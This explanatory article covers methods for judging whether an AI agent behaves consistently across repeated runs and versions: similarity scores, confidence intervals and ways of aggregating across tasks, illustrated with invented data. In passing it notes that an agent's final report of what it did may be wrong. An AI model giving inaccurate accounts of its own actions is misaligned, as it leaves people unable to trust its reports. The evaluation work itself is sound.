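# Judging whether an AI agent behaves consistently: combining per-task similarity scores, confidence intervals and tests for real change

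## What consistent behaviour means and why an unchanged agent varies

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions as well as writing text. It might search a calendar, query a database or send a message, then read the result and choose the next step. Developers often swap in a newer model, reword the instructions or add a tool, and then need to know whether the agent still behaves as it did. Comparing one run from before the change with one from after is not enough, because two runs of the unchanged agent would probably differ too.

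Suppose an office agent receives the request "Book half an hour with Dana next week". The task is the request plus the calendars and address book the agent can use. A run is one complete attempt at the task. In one run, the agent looks up Dana's address, checks both calendars, creates an event for Tuesday at ten and sends an invitation. In another, it skips the address book, chooses Wednesday and words the invitation differently. A trace is the recorded sequence of actions, tool calls and outputs in a run. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines it more formally as a list of tool calls, each with a tool name and its arguments (here, details such as the date and attendee), followed by the final reply.

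A version is one fixed configuration of the agent's model, instructions, tools, memory and settings. A product name is not enough to identify a version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which Kirgis and colleagues queried ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A provider can point an unchanged name at an updated model, so a team that thinks it is repeating a measurement may be comparing two versions.

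### Three questions that share a word

"Is the agent consistent?" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Consistent behaviour can mean that one version of an agent repeats itself on the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "consistency" for repeated runs under identical conditions, and uses "robustness" for stability when conditions change, as when a user rephrases the request. It separates consistency of outcome (whether the agent books the meeting every time), path (whether it takes the same steps) and resources (whether it costs the same). An agent can be consistent and still be wrong, for example if it books the wrong Dana in every run.

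It can also mean that a new version behaves like the reference version, the one whose behaviour serves as the standard. Judging this depends on the answer to the previous question. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) borrows the principle from clinical psychology, where a change in a patient's score counts only if it exceeds what imprecise measurement alone could produce. An early comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 releases by Chen, Zaharia and Zou included such a check. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the same version gave a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases when asked again. Without a figure of that kind, we can't tell whether a 5% disagreement between two versions reflects a real change.

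Consistency can also mean that the agent uses the same approach on different tasks. This is harder to judge, because handling a refund and arranging a meeting require different tools and may share no sequence of steps to compare. The closest evidence covers only how much an agent's runs vary. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ranked four models by this variation on 200 trivia questions that require several searches, then on 50 software repairs, and found the same order both times. Two rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24. This is decent evidence that repeatability carries over from one kind of work to another, but it doesn't show whether any of the models approached both kinds of work in the same way. The methods described below mostly assess consistency on a single task, either within one version of an agent or between two.

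### Where natural variation comes from

Natural variation means the differences between runs that occur although the version has not changed. Its best-known source is random sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

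The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. The temperature, $T$, flattens the probabilities when it is high and concentrates them on the leading token when it is low. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example with four candidate tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The leading token has a probability of .637 at temperature 1 and .869 at temperature 0.5. The chance that two independent runs pick the same token is the sum of the four squared probabilities, which is about 47% at temperature 1 and 76% at 0.5.

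That is one token out of hundreds, and each choice affects the next. In a chat reply, a different token may only change the wording. In an agent, it can change a date or a tool name, and then the agent takes a different action, gets a different response and continues from there. In Yagubyan's experiments, 60% of first divergences fell within the first two steps.

Output can still vary at temperature zero, even though the software then always picks the most probable token. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition can affect the last digits of a sum, which can change which token ranks first when two are almost tied. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He and colleagues, traces most of the effect to server load. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which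 the hardware adds. In the article's test, a large open model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens; then 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". With arithmetic routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This is strong evidence that batch size caused the variation, although the test covered only one model and one prompt.

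The hardware a model runs on can also change its results. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small open models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of graphics-card type, number of cards and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a single result from the average) of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With higher-precision arithmetic, the standard deviation fell to zero. The 9-point figure is an extreme case, as the set has only 30 problems and each one moves the score by more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model varied by about 1 point.

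Variation also comes from outside the model. Dana's calendar fills up, a website changes its layout, or a search service times out. An earlier run can also affect a later one. If the agent actually books Tuesday at ten on the first run, it finds that slot taken on the second and has to behave differently. To measure the agent alone, an evaluator must reset the calendar between runs or use simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, as Yagubyan did.

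The wording of the task also contributes to variation. "Book half an hour with Dana next week" lets the agent choose the day, and several answers are equally good. Yagubyan compared clear requests with deliberately vague ones such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between runs on tool-call arguments was .72 for the clear requests and .52 for the vague ones.

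Finally, the variation may come from the measurement. Many evaluations use a second language model to judge whether a run succeeded, and the judge has all the instabilities just described. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) measured this by having a judge score the same fixed traces three times. The success rates for two models had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points, compared with 1.21 and 0.70 when the whole procedure was repeated with fresh runs. The second model's lower figure for the full repetition mostly shows how rough a standard deviation from three repetitions is, but the judge's contribution is clearly not negligible.

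### How much identical runs differ

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured how much single replies vary when models work without tools. Nicholson sent each prompt 20 or 30 times to two small models, gpt-4o-mini (through OpenAI's service) and llama3.1-8b (on a local machine). The prompts ranged from open requests (summarise a well-known novel) to tightly constrained ones (translate a sentence and answer in exactly two sentences). "Drift" in the title means natural variation, and the experiment does not follow the models over time.

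At temperature zero, the number of distinct replies as a share of runs averaged .24 for gpt-4o-mini and .09 for llama3.1-8b. Word overlap between replies, where 1 means the same set of words, was .89 and .97. At temperature 0.7, nearly every reply was distinct (.99 for both models) and overlap fell to about one half. Swapping in synonyms at temperature zero, which tests robustness by the definitions above, raised gpt-4o-mini's distinct share from .24 to .57, so small changes in wording made its replies vary more than repetition alone did.

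The distinct share cannot fall to zero, because even 30 identical replies count as one distinct text, a share of .03. It can also differ widely from the chance that a second call gives a different reply, which Nicholson offers it as a way to approximate. If 30 runs produce seven distinct texts, the share is .23. When 24 of those runs give the same text and the other six each give a unique one, two runs picked at random differ 37% of the time. When the seven texts are about equally common, two runs differ 89% of the time. Comparing runs in pairs, as the similarity scores in the rest of this subject do, distinguishes these cases.

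The local model's replies still differed somewhat even though Nicholson ran it with fixed random seeds and a batch size of one. Varying batch sizes, the main cause of variation in Thinking Machines' account, therefore can't explain the differences. They may come from the way serving software splits up and caches a long text, which can also alter the arithmetic, but the study did not look for the cause. Because it tested two small models and measured only wording, the study is stronger evidence that variation exists at temperature zero than of how large that variation is for agents.

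Yagubyan tested agents directly, running six models ten times on each of 19 tool-using tasks at temperature 1. The models called tools in a fairly stable order (mean similarity .87), but the arguments varied more (.69), and the final replies matched word for word in under 5% of cases. On the scheduling tasks, which closely resemble the task of scheduling the meeting with Dana, similarity was .91 for tool order and .77 for arguments. Mehta counted distinct sequences of actions and found 2.3 per ten runs for the most stable model and 4.2 for the least stable, so even the most stable model did not come near doing the same thing every time.

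Success rates hide much of this variation. *ReFold* (2026) reports seven agent configurations, each run twice on the same 50 tasks. In six of the seven pairs, the total number of solved tasks changed by only 1 to 3. In one of those six, the total fell from 27 to 24, but the second run failed seven tasks that the first had solved and solved four that the first had failed. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web-development tasks (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail across two equivalent runs at temperature zero.

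Newer models can be much more consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, set to low reasoning effort, five times on the same 50 computer-use tasks. The model earned full credit on 40 tasks in all five runs, on five tasks in none, and on the other five in some runs but not others. Some of this consistency arises because the tasks were easy for the model, and an agent that nearly always succeeds has results that can vary little. The model could still have taken different steps to reach the same result.

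### Mean, standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

In the largest of these studies, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software repairs. One agent, DeepSWE-preview in a minimal set-up, solved 31.4% of the tasks on average, and its score ranged from 28.8% to 32.4% across the ten runs.

The 31.4% is the mean of the ten results, and the standard deviation of 1.0 point describes how far single runs scatter around it. If a developer makes one run before a change and one after, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points (1.0 times the square root of 2) even if the change did nothing. A rise from 31% to 33% could therefore easily be luck, as Bjarnason and colleagues warn based on their data.

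The standard error is the standard deviation that the mean would show if someone repeated the whole ten-run experiment many times. For independent runs, it equals the standard deviation of the individual runs divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 1.0/√10, or about 0.32 points. More runs shrink the standard error but leave the standard deviation roughly the same, because they do not make the agent any steadier.

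A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. For ten runs, a 95% interval extends a little over two standard errors either side of the mean, here about 30.7% to 32.1%. The 95% means that if many researchers repeated the experiment and each computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean.

The 95% confidence interval estimates the true mean, though people often misread it as the range that contains 95% of runs. The run at 28.8% lies well outside it. The true mean is a fixed number that this interval either contains or misses, so 95% is not the probability that the mean lies between 30.7% and 32.1%, though it is often read that way. Giving the mean a probability would require a further assumption about which values were plausible before the experiment. The interval also covers only variation that the experiment repeated. All ten runs used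 the same 500 tasks, so it describes this agent on those tasks. A claim about software repairs in general would have to allow for which tasks happened to be in the set. The interval also can't correct for a judge who is wrong in the same way every time.

### Two versions on ten tasks

This example uses invented data, small enough to check by hand. A developer has updated an agent and runs both the reference version and the new version five times on each of ten tasks. A similarity score from 0 to 1 measures how alike two runs of the same task are.

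On each task, five runs of one version make ten pairs, so the two versions give 20 within-version pairs. Within-version similarity, W, is the mean score of each version's ten pairs, averaged over the two versions. Pairing each run of the reference version with each run of the new version gives 25 more pairs, whose mean score is the cross-version similarity, X. The similarity gap, D, is W minus X. It measures how much less similar runs from different versions are than runs from the same version.

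| Task | W | X | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .95 | .94 | .01 |
| 2 | .92 | .90 | .02 |
| 3 | .90 | .89 | .01 |
| 4 | .88 | .85 | .03 |
| 5 | .85 | .84 | .01 |
| 6 | .93 | .91 | .02 |
| 7 | .60 | .58 | .02 |
| 8 | .97 | .97 | .00 |
| 9 | .80 | .52 | .28 |
| 10 | .70 | .70 | .00 |
| **Mean** | **.85** | **.81** | **.04** |

Tasks 7 and 9 have similarly low scores in the X column (.58 and .52), but that column alone doesn't show why. On task 7, runs of the same version are not much more similar (.60) than runs of different versions, so nearly all of the low score comes from natural variation. On task 9, runs of the same version are fairly similar (.80), and similarity drops only when the runs come from different versions.

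It is hard to tell from the mean gap of .04 whether the agent has changed. Task 9 accounts for .28 of the total gap of .40, and without it the mean gap would be just over .01. The update may have changed how the agent handles one kind of task and left the rest alone. It is also possible that the five runs per version were unrepresentative on task 9, in which case another five might close most of the gap. The other gaps are tiny, but eight of the ten tasks have a gap above zero and none has a gap below zero.

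## Scoring how alike two runs are

W and X in the table above are averages of similarity scores, each comparing one pair of runs. An evaluator can compute these scores in many ways, and the choice of method determines which changes in behaviour the scores can detect.

An agent runs twice on the request to book half an hour with Dana. In the first run, it searches the address book, reads Dana's calendar, books a slot and emails an invitation. The second run is the same except that it skips the calendar. As lists of actions, the first run is [search, read, book, email] and the second is [search, book, email].

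### Comparing the actions

The simplest score is exact match, which is 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 otherwise. This pair scores 0. The average over many pairs is the share of pairs whose runs took the same path, which is easy to interpret. But a run that skips one step scores no better than a run that does something else entirely. The average score also falls quickly as runs get longer. If two runs agree at each step with a probability of 0.9, independently of the other steps, ten-step runs match exactly only 35% of the time.

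First-action match compares only the first action of each run, so this pair scores 1. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) uses it because all runs of a task start from the same prompt, which makes their first actions directly comparable.

Set overlap, or Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct actions that the two runs share by the number that occur in either:

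$$J = \frac{|S_a \cap S_b|}{|S_a \cup S_b|}$$

Here $S_a$ and $S_b$ are the sets of distinct actions in runs $a$ and $b$. The example runs share three actions out of four, so they score .75. Set overlap ignores the order of actions and how often each one is repeated.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares how often each action occurs. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the shares of action $i$ in the two runs, and $m_i$ the average of the two shares:

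$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

In the first run, each action has a share of 1/4. In the second, search, book and email have 1/3 each and read has 0. The averages are 7/24 for the three shared actions and 1/8 for read. The first sum is .083 and the second is .193, so the divergence is half their total, .138. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 (identical shares) to 1 (no actions in common). Subtracting it from one gives a similarity of .86.

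Edit similarity takes account of order. The edit distance $d(a,b)$, also called the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer list puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$E = 1 - \frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

Deleting "read" turns the first list into the second, so the distance is 1. The longer list has four actions, so the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = .75.

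The next table compares the first run (search, read, book, email) with five possible second runs.

| Second run | Exact match | First action | Set overlap | Frequencies | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| search, book, email | 0 | 1 | .75 | .86 | .75 |
| search, book, read, email | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | .50 |
| search, read, read, read, book, email | 0 | 1 | 1 | .95 | .67 |
| search, read, book, email, all done twice | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | .50 |
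| search, read, book, email, for the wrong Dana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the agent books before it looks at the calendar, and only exact match and edit similarity change. In the fourth, Dana gets two meetings, but the frequency score stays at 1 because it uses shares instead of counts. Edit similarity detects more differences than the other scores, but it weighs every edit equally, so failing to read the calendar lowers the score as much as failing to book the meeting.

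### Comparing arguments, text and outcomes

The agent that invites the wrong Dana scores 1 throughout because these scores use only the names of the actions. Yagubyan's argument consistency also compares each call's arguments and their values. It lines up two runs by step number and applies the Jaccard formula to the arguments and values at each step that both runs reach. If two booking calls agree on the attendee and the duration, but one has Tuesday and the other Wednesday, they share two of four distinct argument values and score .50.

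Matching runs by step number can make argument consistency look too low when one run skips a step. Suppose the two runs in the main example use identical arguments wherever they call the same tool. Step 1 matches, but step 2 compares read with book, and step 3 compares book with email. Argument consistency is then .33, although no argument has changed. An evaluator can avoid this by first using the edit distance to align the runs, so that book is compared with book. Values are also compared literally, so "Alice" and "alice" count as different, as do two invitations that say the same thing in different words.

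For free text, evaluators often use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual score for two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and most pairs of related texts get well above zero. It usually stays high when a text is reworded, but it can also miss small differences that matter. "I booked Tuesday at ten" and "I booked Wednesday at ten" are about the same thing and would normally score close to 1. Scores can also fall in a narrow range in practice. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 model configurations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and BERTScore, which matches words through their embeddings, ranged only from .89 to .95.

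Bouchard and Chauhan instead used a model that estimates the probability that two final messages contradict each other, which should catch the change of day. But the final message is often only the agent's report of what it did, and the report may be wrong.

A judge model can consider actions, arguments and text together. In the same study, a judge read two full transcripts and decided whether they reached the same task-relevant outcome. Such a judge can count two runs as alike when they reach the same booking by different routes, and as different when nearly identical routes lead to different Danas. Its judgments depend on its instructions. Yang and colleagues asked their judge to rate pairs from 1 to 5 on wording, structure and the fit between stated intentions and actions, and told it to treat a shared type of mistake as a strong sign of similarity.

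Bouchard and Chauhan tested how well such scores predict success, using five models on 478 tasks. They compared one run at temperature zero with three at temperature 0.7, assuming that an agent is more likely to be wrong when its runs differ. Among the scores based on repeated runs, judged equivalence and set overlap usually predicted success best. No method was best in every case, and the confidence intervals were wide. The result is useful for choosing which runs to double-check, but a score that predicts failure well may not be good at detecting a change of version.

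Judges also add noise to the scores. When Yang and colleagues had their judge rate the same material twice, it gave the same rating 54% of the time at its default temperature and 79% at temperature zero. In a set of 50 comparisons, two different judge models agreed exactly on 46% and came within one point on 94%. The standard deviation of repeated ratings fell by roughly half when runs were compared stage by stage (such as identifying the customer, then carrying out the request) instead of as whole transcripts.

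Random judge errors can shrink the measured gap between within-version and cross-version similarity. Suppose a judge that answers only "same" or "different" is wrong 10% of the time in each direction. If 90% of within-version pairs and 50% of cross-version pairs are truly equivalent, the judge will on average report 82% and 50%, so the gap shrinks from .40 to .32. Averaging more verdicts makes the estimate steadier, but it stays centred on .32. Taking a majority vote on each pair recovers some of the gap, provided the judge does not make the same error every time. *AgentHabit* (2026), which compares the behavioural profiles of different models, uses repeated judgments in computing its confidence intervals, so the intervals reflect the judge's inconsistency as well as the agents'.

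### One name, several formulas

The .86 in the worked example is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Some evaluators take the square root of the divergence first, which gives the Jensen–Shannon distance. The square root of .138 is .371, so the same two runs score .63.

A Princeton group has used both forms. In their paper, Rabanser and colleagues define the frequency score as one minus the divergence, averaged over all pairs of runs. In March 2026, the *Methodology* page of the project's website gave the square-root form and compared only successful runs. The page also had a different formula for consistency of outcome, which the group has since corrected in the paper. The paper is therefore probably the better guide to the intended definition, but it doesn't show which form produced a given number on the website. Neither source gives the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms,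 the example scores .90 or .69, so one pair of runs can have four different "Jensen–Shannon" similarities.

The choice of form can affect the conclusions as well as the scores. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents scored substantially higher on frequencies than on order, and inferred that agents choose similar actions from run to run but vary the order. Princeton's *Key Findings* page repeats the claim. In the worked pair, the first form gives the same pattern (.86 for frequencies, .75 for order) and the second reverses it (.63 and .75). Yet the actions that the two runs share come in the same order, and both scores are below 1 only because one run leaves out a step.

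A gap between two scores on different scales is therefore weak evidence about order. A better test is to sort both lists alphabetically and recompute the edit similarity, since any increase must come from removing differences in order. For the worked pair, the edit similarity stays at .75. The two averages don't establish the Princeton finding, though it may well be right, since the square-root form would have worked against it.

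*COGENT* (2026), a paper on agents that simulate human computer users, applies the square-root form to action counts pooled across tasks, so longer runs have more influence. It compares sequences only up to the length of the shorter one. This cuts the worked pair to "search, read, book" and "search, book, email", and lowers their order similarity from .75 to .33, whether one counts edits or mismatched positions.

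Two published scores are comparable only if the formula, the base of the logarithm, the treatment of runs of unequal length and the selection of runs all match. A team monitoring its own agent can avoid mismatches by keeping the traces and recomputing the scores for both versions of the agent with the same code.

### How consistency relates to correctness

Yagubyan's study is the most direct test of whether these scores are related to the quality of an agent's work. Its 19 tasks cover data retrieval, scheduling, computation, combinations of several tools and deliberately vague requests, with three or four of each kind. The six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B) produced 1,140 traces in all.

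The study's tool-sequence similarity, .87, is the edit similarity between tool orders, averaged over all pairs of runs. Its 95% confidence interval is .84 to .90. Argument consistency averaged .69, with an interval of .64 to .74. By model, sequence similarity ranged from .71 for Llama to .92 for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o called its tools in a fairly stable order (.87) but had the lowest argument consistency (.57). Part of the gap between the two averages comes from the step-number alignment described above, because any skipped or added step also lowers argument consistency.

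Yagubyan then scored every trace as correct or incorrect, and 77.1% were correct. Where sequence similarity was high, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where it was low. The text describes these groups as halves split at the median, but a figure caption gives the same percentages for the top and bottom thirds, with 77% in the middle. If they are thirds, a comparison of halves would show a smaller difference. Argument consistency had almost no correlation with correctness (.12, against .32 for sequence similarity), and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign.

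The data don't fully support that conclusion. A trace counted as correct only if it included every required tool, so a run that skipped one failed by definition and also lowered sequence similarity. Arguments had to match in only a few key places, so most variation in them could not cause a failure. For the request "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", any call that listed calendar events was enough.

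The sample is also small for a claim of no effect. The reported p-values fit a sample of about 75 combinations of model and task, although six models and 19 tasks would give 114. With 75 combinations, the 95% interval around the correlation of .12 runs from about −.11 to .34, which includes the value found for sequence similarity.

The link between stable sequences and success is more credible, but some of it may come from the tasks. An easy, clearly worded task probably makes an agent both consistent and correct. The comparison is also between combinations of model and task rather than individual runs, so it doesn't show that a run with an unusual sequence is likely to be wrong. Yagubyan still recommends flagging such runs, and checking only the first two tool calls to save effort, which would miss the 40% of first divergences that come later.

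All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and their makers have since replaced them, so the average scores are a poor guide to current agents. The finding that agents vary more in the arguments they pass to tools than in the tools they choose may still hold. For example, only one tool may be suitable for booking a meeting, but an agent can word the meeting's title in many ways.

### When the task dictates the actions

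An agent has to call the booking tool to book a meeting, so all successful runs share that call. When a task leaves few choices, even very different agents can get nearly identical similarity scores.

Yang and colleagues designed a score to address this problem. They used 150 customer-service tasks from two public benchmarks, set in a simulated airline, shop and phone company. For each task, they called a tool mandatory if every model that succeeded had used it, and optional if only some had. Their score is the share of optional tools that two models either both used or both skipped. In the example with Dana, suppose that search, book and email are mandatory and that reading the calendar is optional. Only one of the two runs read the calendar, so they score 0, whereas set overlap gave .75.

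Counting all tools, instead of leaving out the mandatory ones, raised similarity to Claude Sonnet 4.5 by an average of 12.2 percentage points for three models from other companies. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 66.7% to 82.5%, while Claude Opus 4.1, from the same company as the reference model, stayed at 87.5%, so the gap between them shrank from 20.8 points to 5.0.

Mandatory tools also shrink the similarity gap between two versions of one agent. If three of the four tools in a task are mandatory, both versions agree on those three every time, and only the fourth can vary. A gap of .40 on the optional tool then becomes a gap of .10 in agreement over all four, which is much easier to mistake for natural variation.

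To test their method for detecting distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output, Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 200 runs by Claude. Their full measure averages the optional-tool score with two scores for other tool-use habits. On this measure, the trained model's similarity to Claude rose from .59 to .72, while its similarity to a DeepSeek model that played no part in the training fell from .64 to .59. A general score for the similarity of action graphs rose by about .2 for both. This is good evidence that a general score can rise because a model has become more competent, even if it isn't imitating the model it is compared with. The evidence for the optional-tool score itself is weaker, since that score rose by only .05 for Claude. The experiment also covered only one trained model.

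Instructions can also determine which actions an agent takes. In a small test on 14 tasks, Yang and colleagues moved GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from a minimal set-up to OpenHands, an agent framework that gives more detailed instructions, such as to combine actions. Agreement between the two models on optional tools rose from .21 to .76. A developer who replaces the model but keeps a long set of instructions may therefore see little change, but that result would not hold for the same two models with looser instructions.

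The range of available actions may matter in the same way. *AgentMark* (2026) measured how much the probabilities that models gave to their possible actions diverged between repeated runs. The divergence was .18 on ToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks, and .46 in ALFWorld, a simulated household. The paper cites the narrower choice of actions in tool use as a reason for the gap, but it tested a different model in each setting, so some of the gap may be due to the models.

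### Scores at the ceiling

On task 8 of the invented data, W and X are both .97. The update may not have changed the agent's behaviour on that task, or nearly any two runs of the task might score .97, in which case the score could not have shown a change.

Some scores are close to the maximum because the task is easy. Yang and colleagues compared Claude, Kimi-K2 and GPT-5 on sequencing habits, such as whether a model checks a record after changing it. All three pairs of models scored between .89 and .91 when both models succeeded, but between .58 and .83 when both failed, because models differ more in how they respond to problems. Rabanser and colleagues also found that most models scored near the maximum on robustness to tool faults.

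The formula can also push scores close to the maximum. Yang and colleagues' score for how a model reuses tool results gives each run three numbers: the share of calls that use an earlier result, the length of the longest chain of such calls, and the share of reused results that feed two or more later calls. The score is the cosine between the two runs' numbers. The chain length dominates the result because it can be 3 or 4, while the shares never exceed 1. A run with values of .5, 3 and .2 and another with .8, 4 and .5 differ on all three numbers, yet their similarity is .998. Two runs that never reuse a result have zeros for all three numbers, and Yang and colleagues give them a score of 1, the same as a perfect match.

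A developer can check for a ceiling by deliberately changing the agent. For example, telling it never to read the calendar before booking should lower cross-version similarity on any task where it normally reads the calendar first. If the score stays at .97, the developer needs a finer score or a task that leaves the agent more choice.

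## Combining scores within and across tasks

After scoring every pair of runs, an evaluator gets a single figure for the agent by averaging the pairs within each task, then averaging the tasks, and, if there are several kinds of score, combining those. The order matters because it determines how much each task counts.

### Pairs first, then tasks

Suppose an agent completes ten runs of task A but only three of task B, because a server fails partway through. Ten runs make 45 pairs and three runs make 3. The pairs' similarity scores average .95 on task A and .50 on task B. Averaging within each task and then across the two gives (.95 + .50)/2 = .725. Averaging all 48 pairs at once gives .92, because 45 of them come from task A.

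In symbols, let task $t$ have $K_t$ runs, and let $s_{t,ij}$ be the similarity of its runs $i$ and $j$. The task's score and the aggregate over $T$ tasks are then:

$$\bar{s}_t = \frac{2}{K_t(K_t-1)}\sum_{i<j} s_{t,ij} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar{s}_t$$

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of runs, so task A counts 15 times as much as task B in the pooled average, although it has only about three times as many runs and nobody decided it was more important. If the server fails during task A next month instead, the pooled average drops from .92 to .53 even though the agent behaves as before. The average of the task scores stays at .725.

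Task B's score is uncertain because it comes from only three runs, and that uncertainty should widen the confidence interval. It should not reduce the task's weight, because the combined score would then mostly reflect whichever tasks happened to run smoothly.

Within-version similarity, W, weights the two versions equally for the same reason, even if one has more runs. Both versions' values are worth keeping along with their average, since an update can make an agent steadier or more erratic.

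### Choosing a summary

The mean is only one way to summarise a set of task scores. The table shows six summaries of the similarity gaps for the ten invented tasks. Task 9 has a gap of .28, and no other gap exceeds .03.

| Summary | Value | Question | Change it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | .04 | How large is the gap on average? | A large change on a few tasks |
| Weighted mean (task 9 counts five times) | .11 | How large is it where it matters most? | A change on tasks with little weight |
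| Median | .015 | How large is it on a typical task? | Any change on fewer than half the tasks |
| 90th percentile | .06 or .26 | How large is it on the worst tenth of tasks? | A change on most other tasks |
| Largest gap | .28 | How large is it on the worst task? | A change on every other task |
| Share of gaps above .10 | 10% | How many tasks have changed noticeably? | Many small changes |

A low similarity score is bad, just as a high gap is, so someone summarising similarity scores would use a low percentile, the minimum or the share of tasks below a limit.

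The mean would also be .04 if every task had a gap of .04, but that would be a very different kind of update. A mean well above the median suggests that the change is concentrated in a few tasks.

A weighted mean suits an agent whose tasks differ in importance, but the weights can decide the result. If task 9 is a refund and the others are calendar queries, a developer might give the refund five times the normal weight and get a mean of .11. If customers almost never ask for refunds, another developer might give it one-fifth of the normal weight and get .02. Both choices are reasonable, so the developer should choose the weights before seeing the scores.

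Percentiles are reliable only with many tasks. Excel's two percentile functions give 90th percentiles of .055 and .255 for these ten gaps, because they interpolate differently between the two largest values. With several hundred tasks, the two results would normally be almost the same.

The largest gap is useful when a single bad task is unacceptable, but it grows with the number of tasks even if the agent hasn't changed. Suppose each measured gap varies by chance, following a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of .03. The largest gap then averages about .05 with 10 tasks and .08 with 100. A developer who expands the test set could mistake that growth for a change in the agent.

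The share of tasks with a gap above the limit is easy to explain to someone who has to approve an update. However, it would not change if one task's gap grew from .28 to .60, or if the gaps on all the other tasks rose from .00 to .09. The limit should apply to the gap rather than to cross-version similarity, X, because a limit of .60 on X would also flag task 7, where the variation is mostly natural.

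For every summary except the mean, the evaluator should also subtract X from W on each task before summarising. The lowest W is .60, on task 7, and the lowest X is .52, on task 9. Subtracting these minimums gives .08, but they come from unrelated tasks, and the result badly understates the largest gap on any one task. With means, the order makes no difference (.85 − .81 = .04).

The mean gap is a sensible headline figure for most purposes because every task contributes to it. The developer should also report the share of tasks with gaps above a limit and keep the full list of gaps, which shows that task 9 needs attention.

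### Comparing only the successful runs

Some evaluators leave out failed runs. Princeton's *Methodology* page describes this rule for the scores that compare actions, on the grounds that failed runs may vary for unrelated reasons. This reasoning has some merit, since a run that crashes halfway is poor evidence of how the agent usually acts. But the filter also changes which runs and tasks the average covers.

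Suppose the reference version books a meeting correctly in all five runs. The new version does so in two, but in the other three it skips the calendar and double-books Dana. Two successful runs from different versions have a similarity of .95, while a successful run and a failed one have a similarity of .40. Over all 25 cross-version pairs, X is .62. If only successful runs count, X is .95, because the 10 remaining pairs leave out the three runs in which the agent's behaviour changed.

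The filter can also remove whole tasks, because a task with fewer than two successes has no pairs left. An agent with a 30% chance of success on a task has a 53% chance of getting fewer than two successes in five runs. At a 90% chance of success, this almost never happens. A weak agent's average therefore comes mostly from the tasks on which it often succeeds.

This may affect published comparisons. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website accompanying the work of Rabanser and colleagues, lists 15 agents. The top-ranked agent, with 74.6% accuracy, and another with 27.6% accuracy have the same score for action frequencies (.87). The less accurate agent may really be that consistent, but if only successful runs counted, the two scores come from largely different sets of tasks. It is unclear whether only successful runs counted, because the formula given by Rabanser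 and colleagues covers all pairs of runs.

An evaluator who filters out failed runs can reduce the problems this causes by using only tasks on which both versions succeeded at least twice, and by stating how many tasks and runs remain. The evaluator should also report the success rates and the unfiltered score next to the filtered one.

### A published composite

The third step is to combine different kinds of score, and Rabanser and colleagues give a well-documented example. They had each agent attempt every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing and file handling, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated airline customer. They left out the other 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

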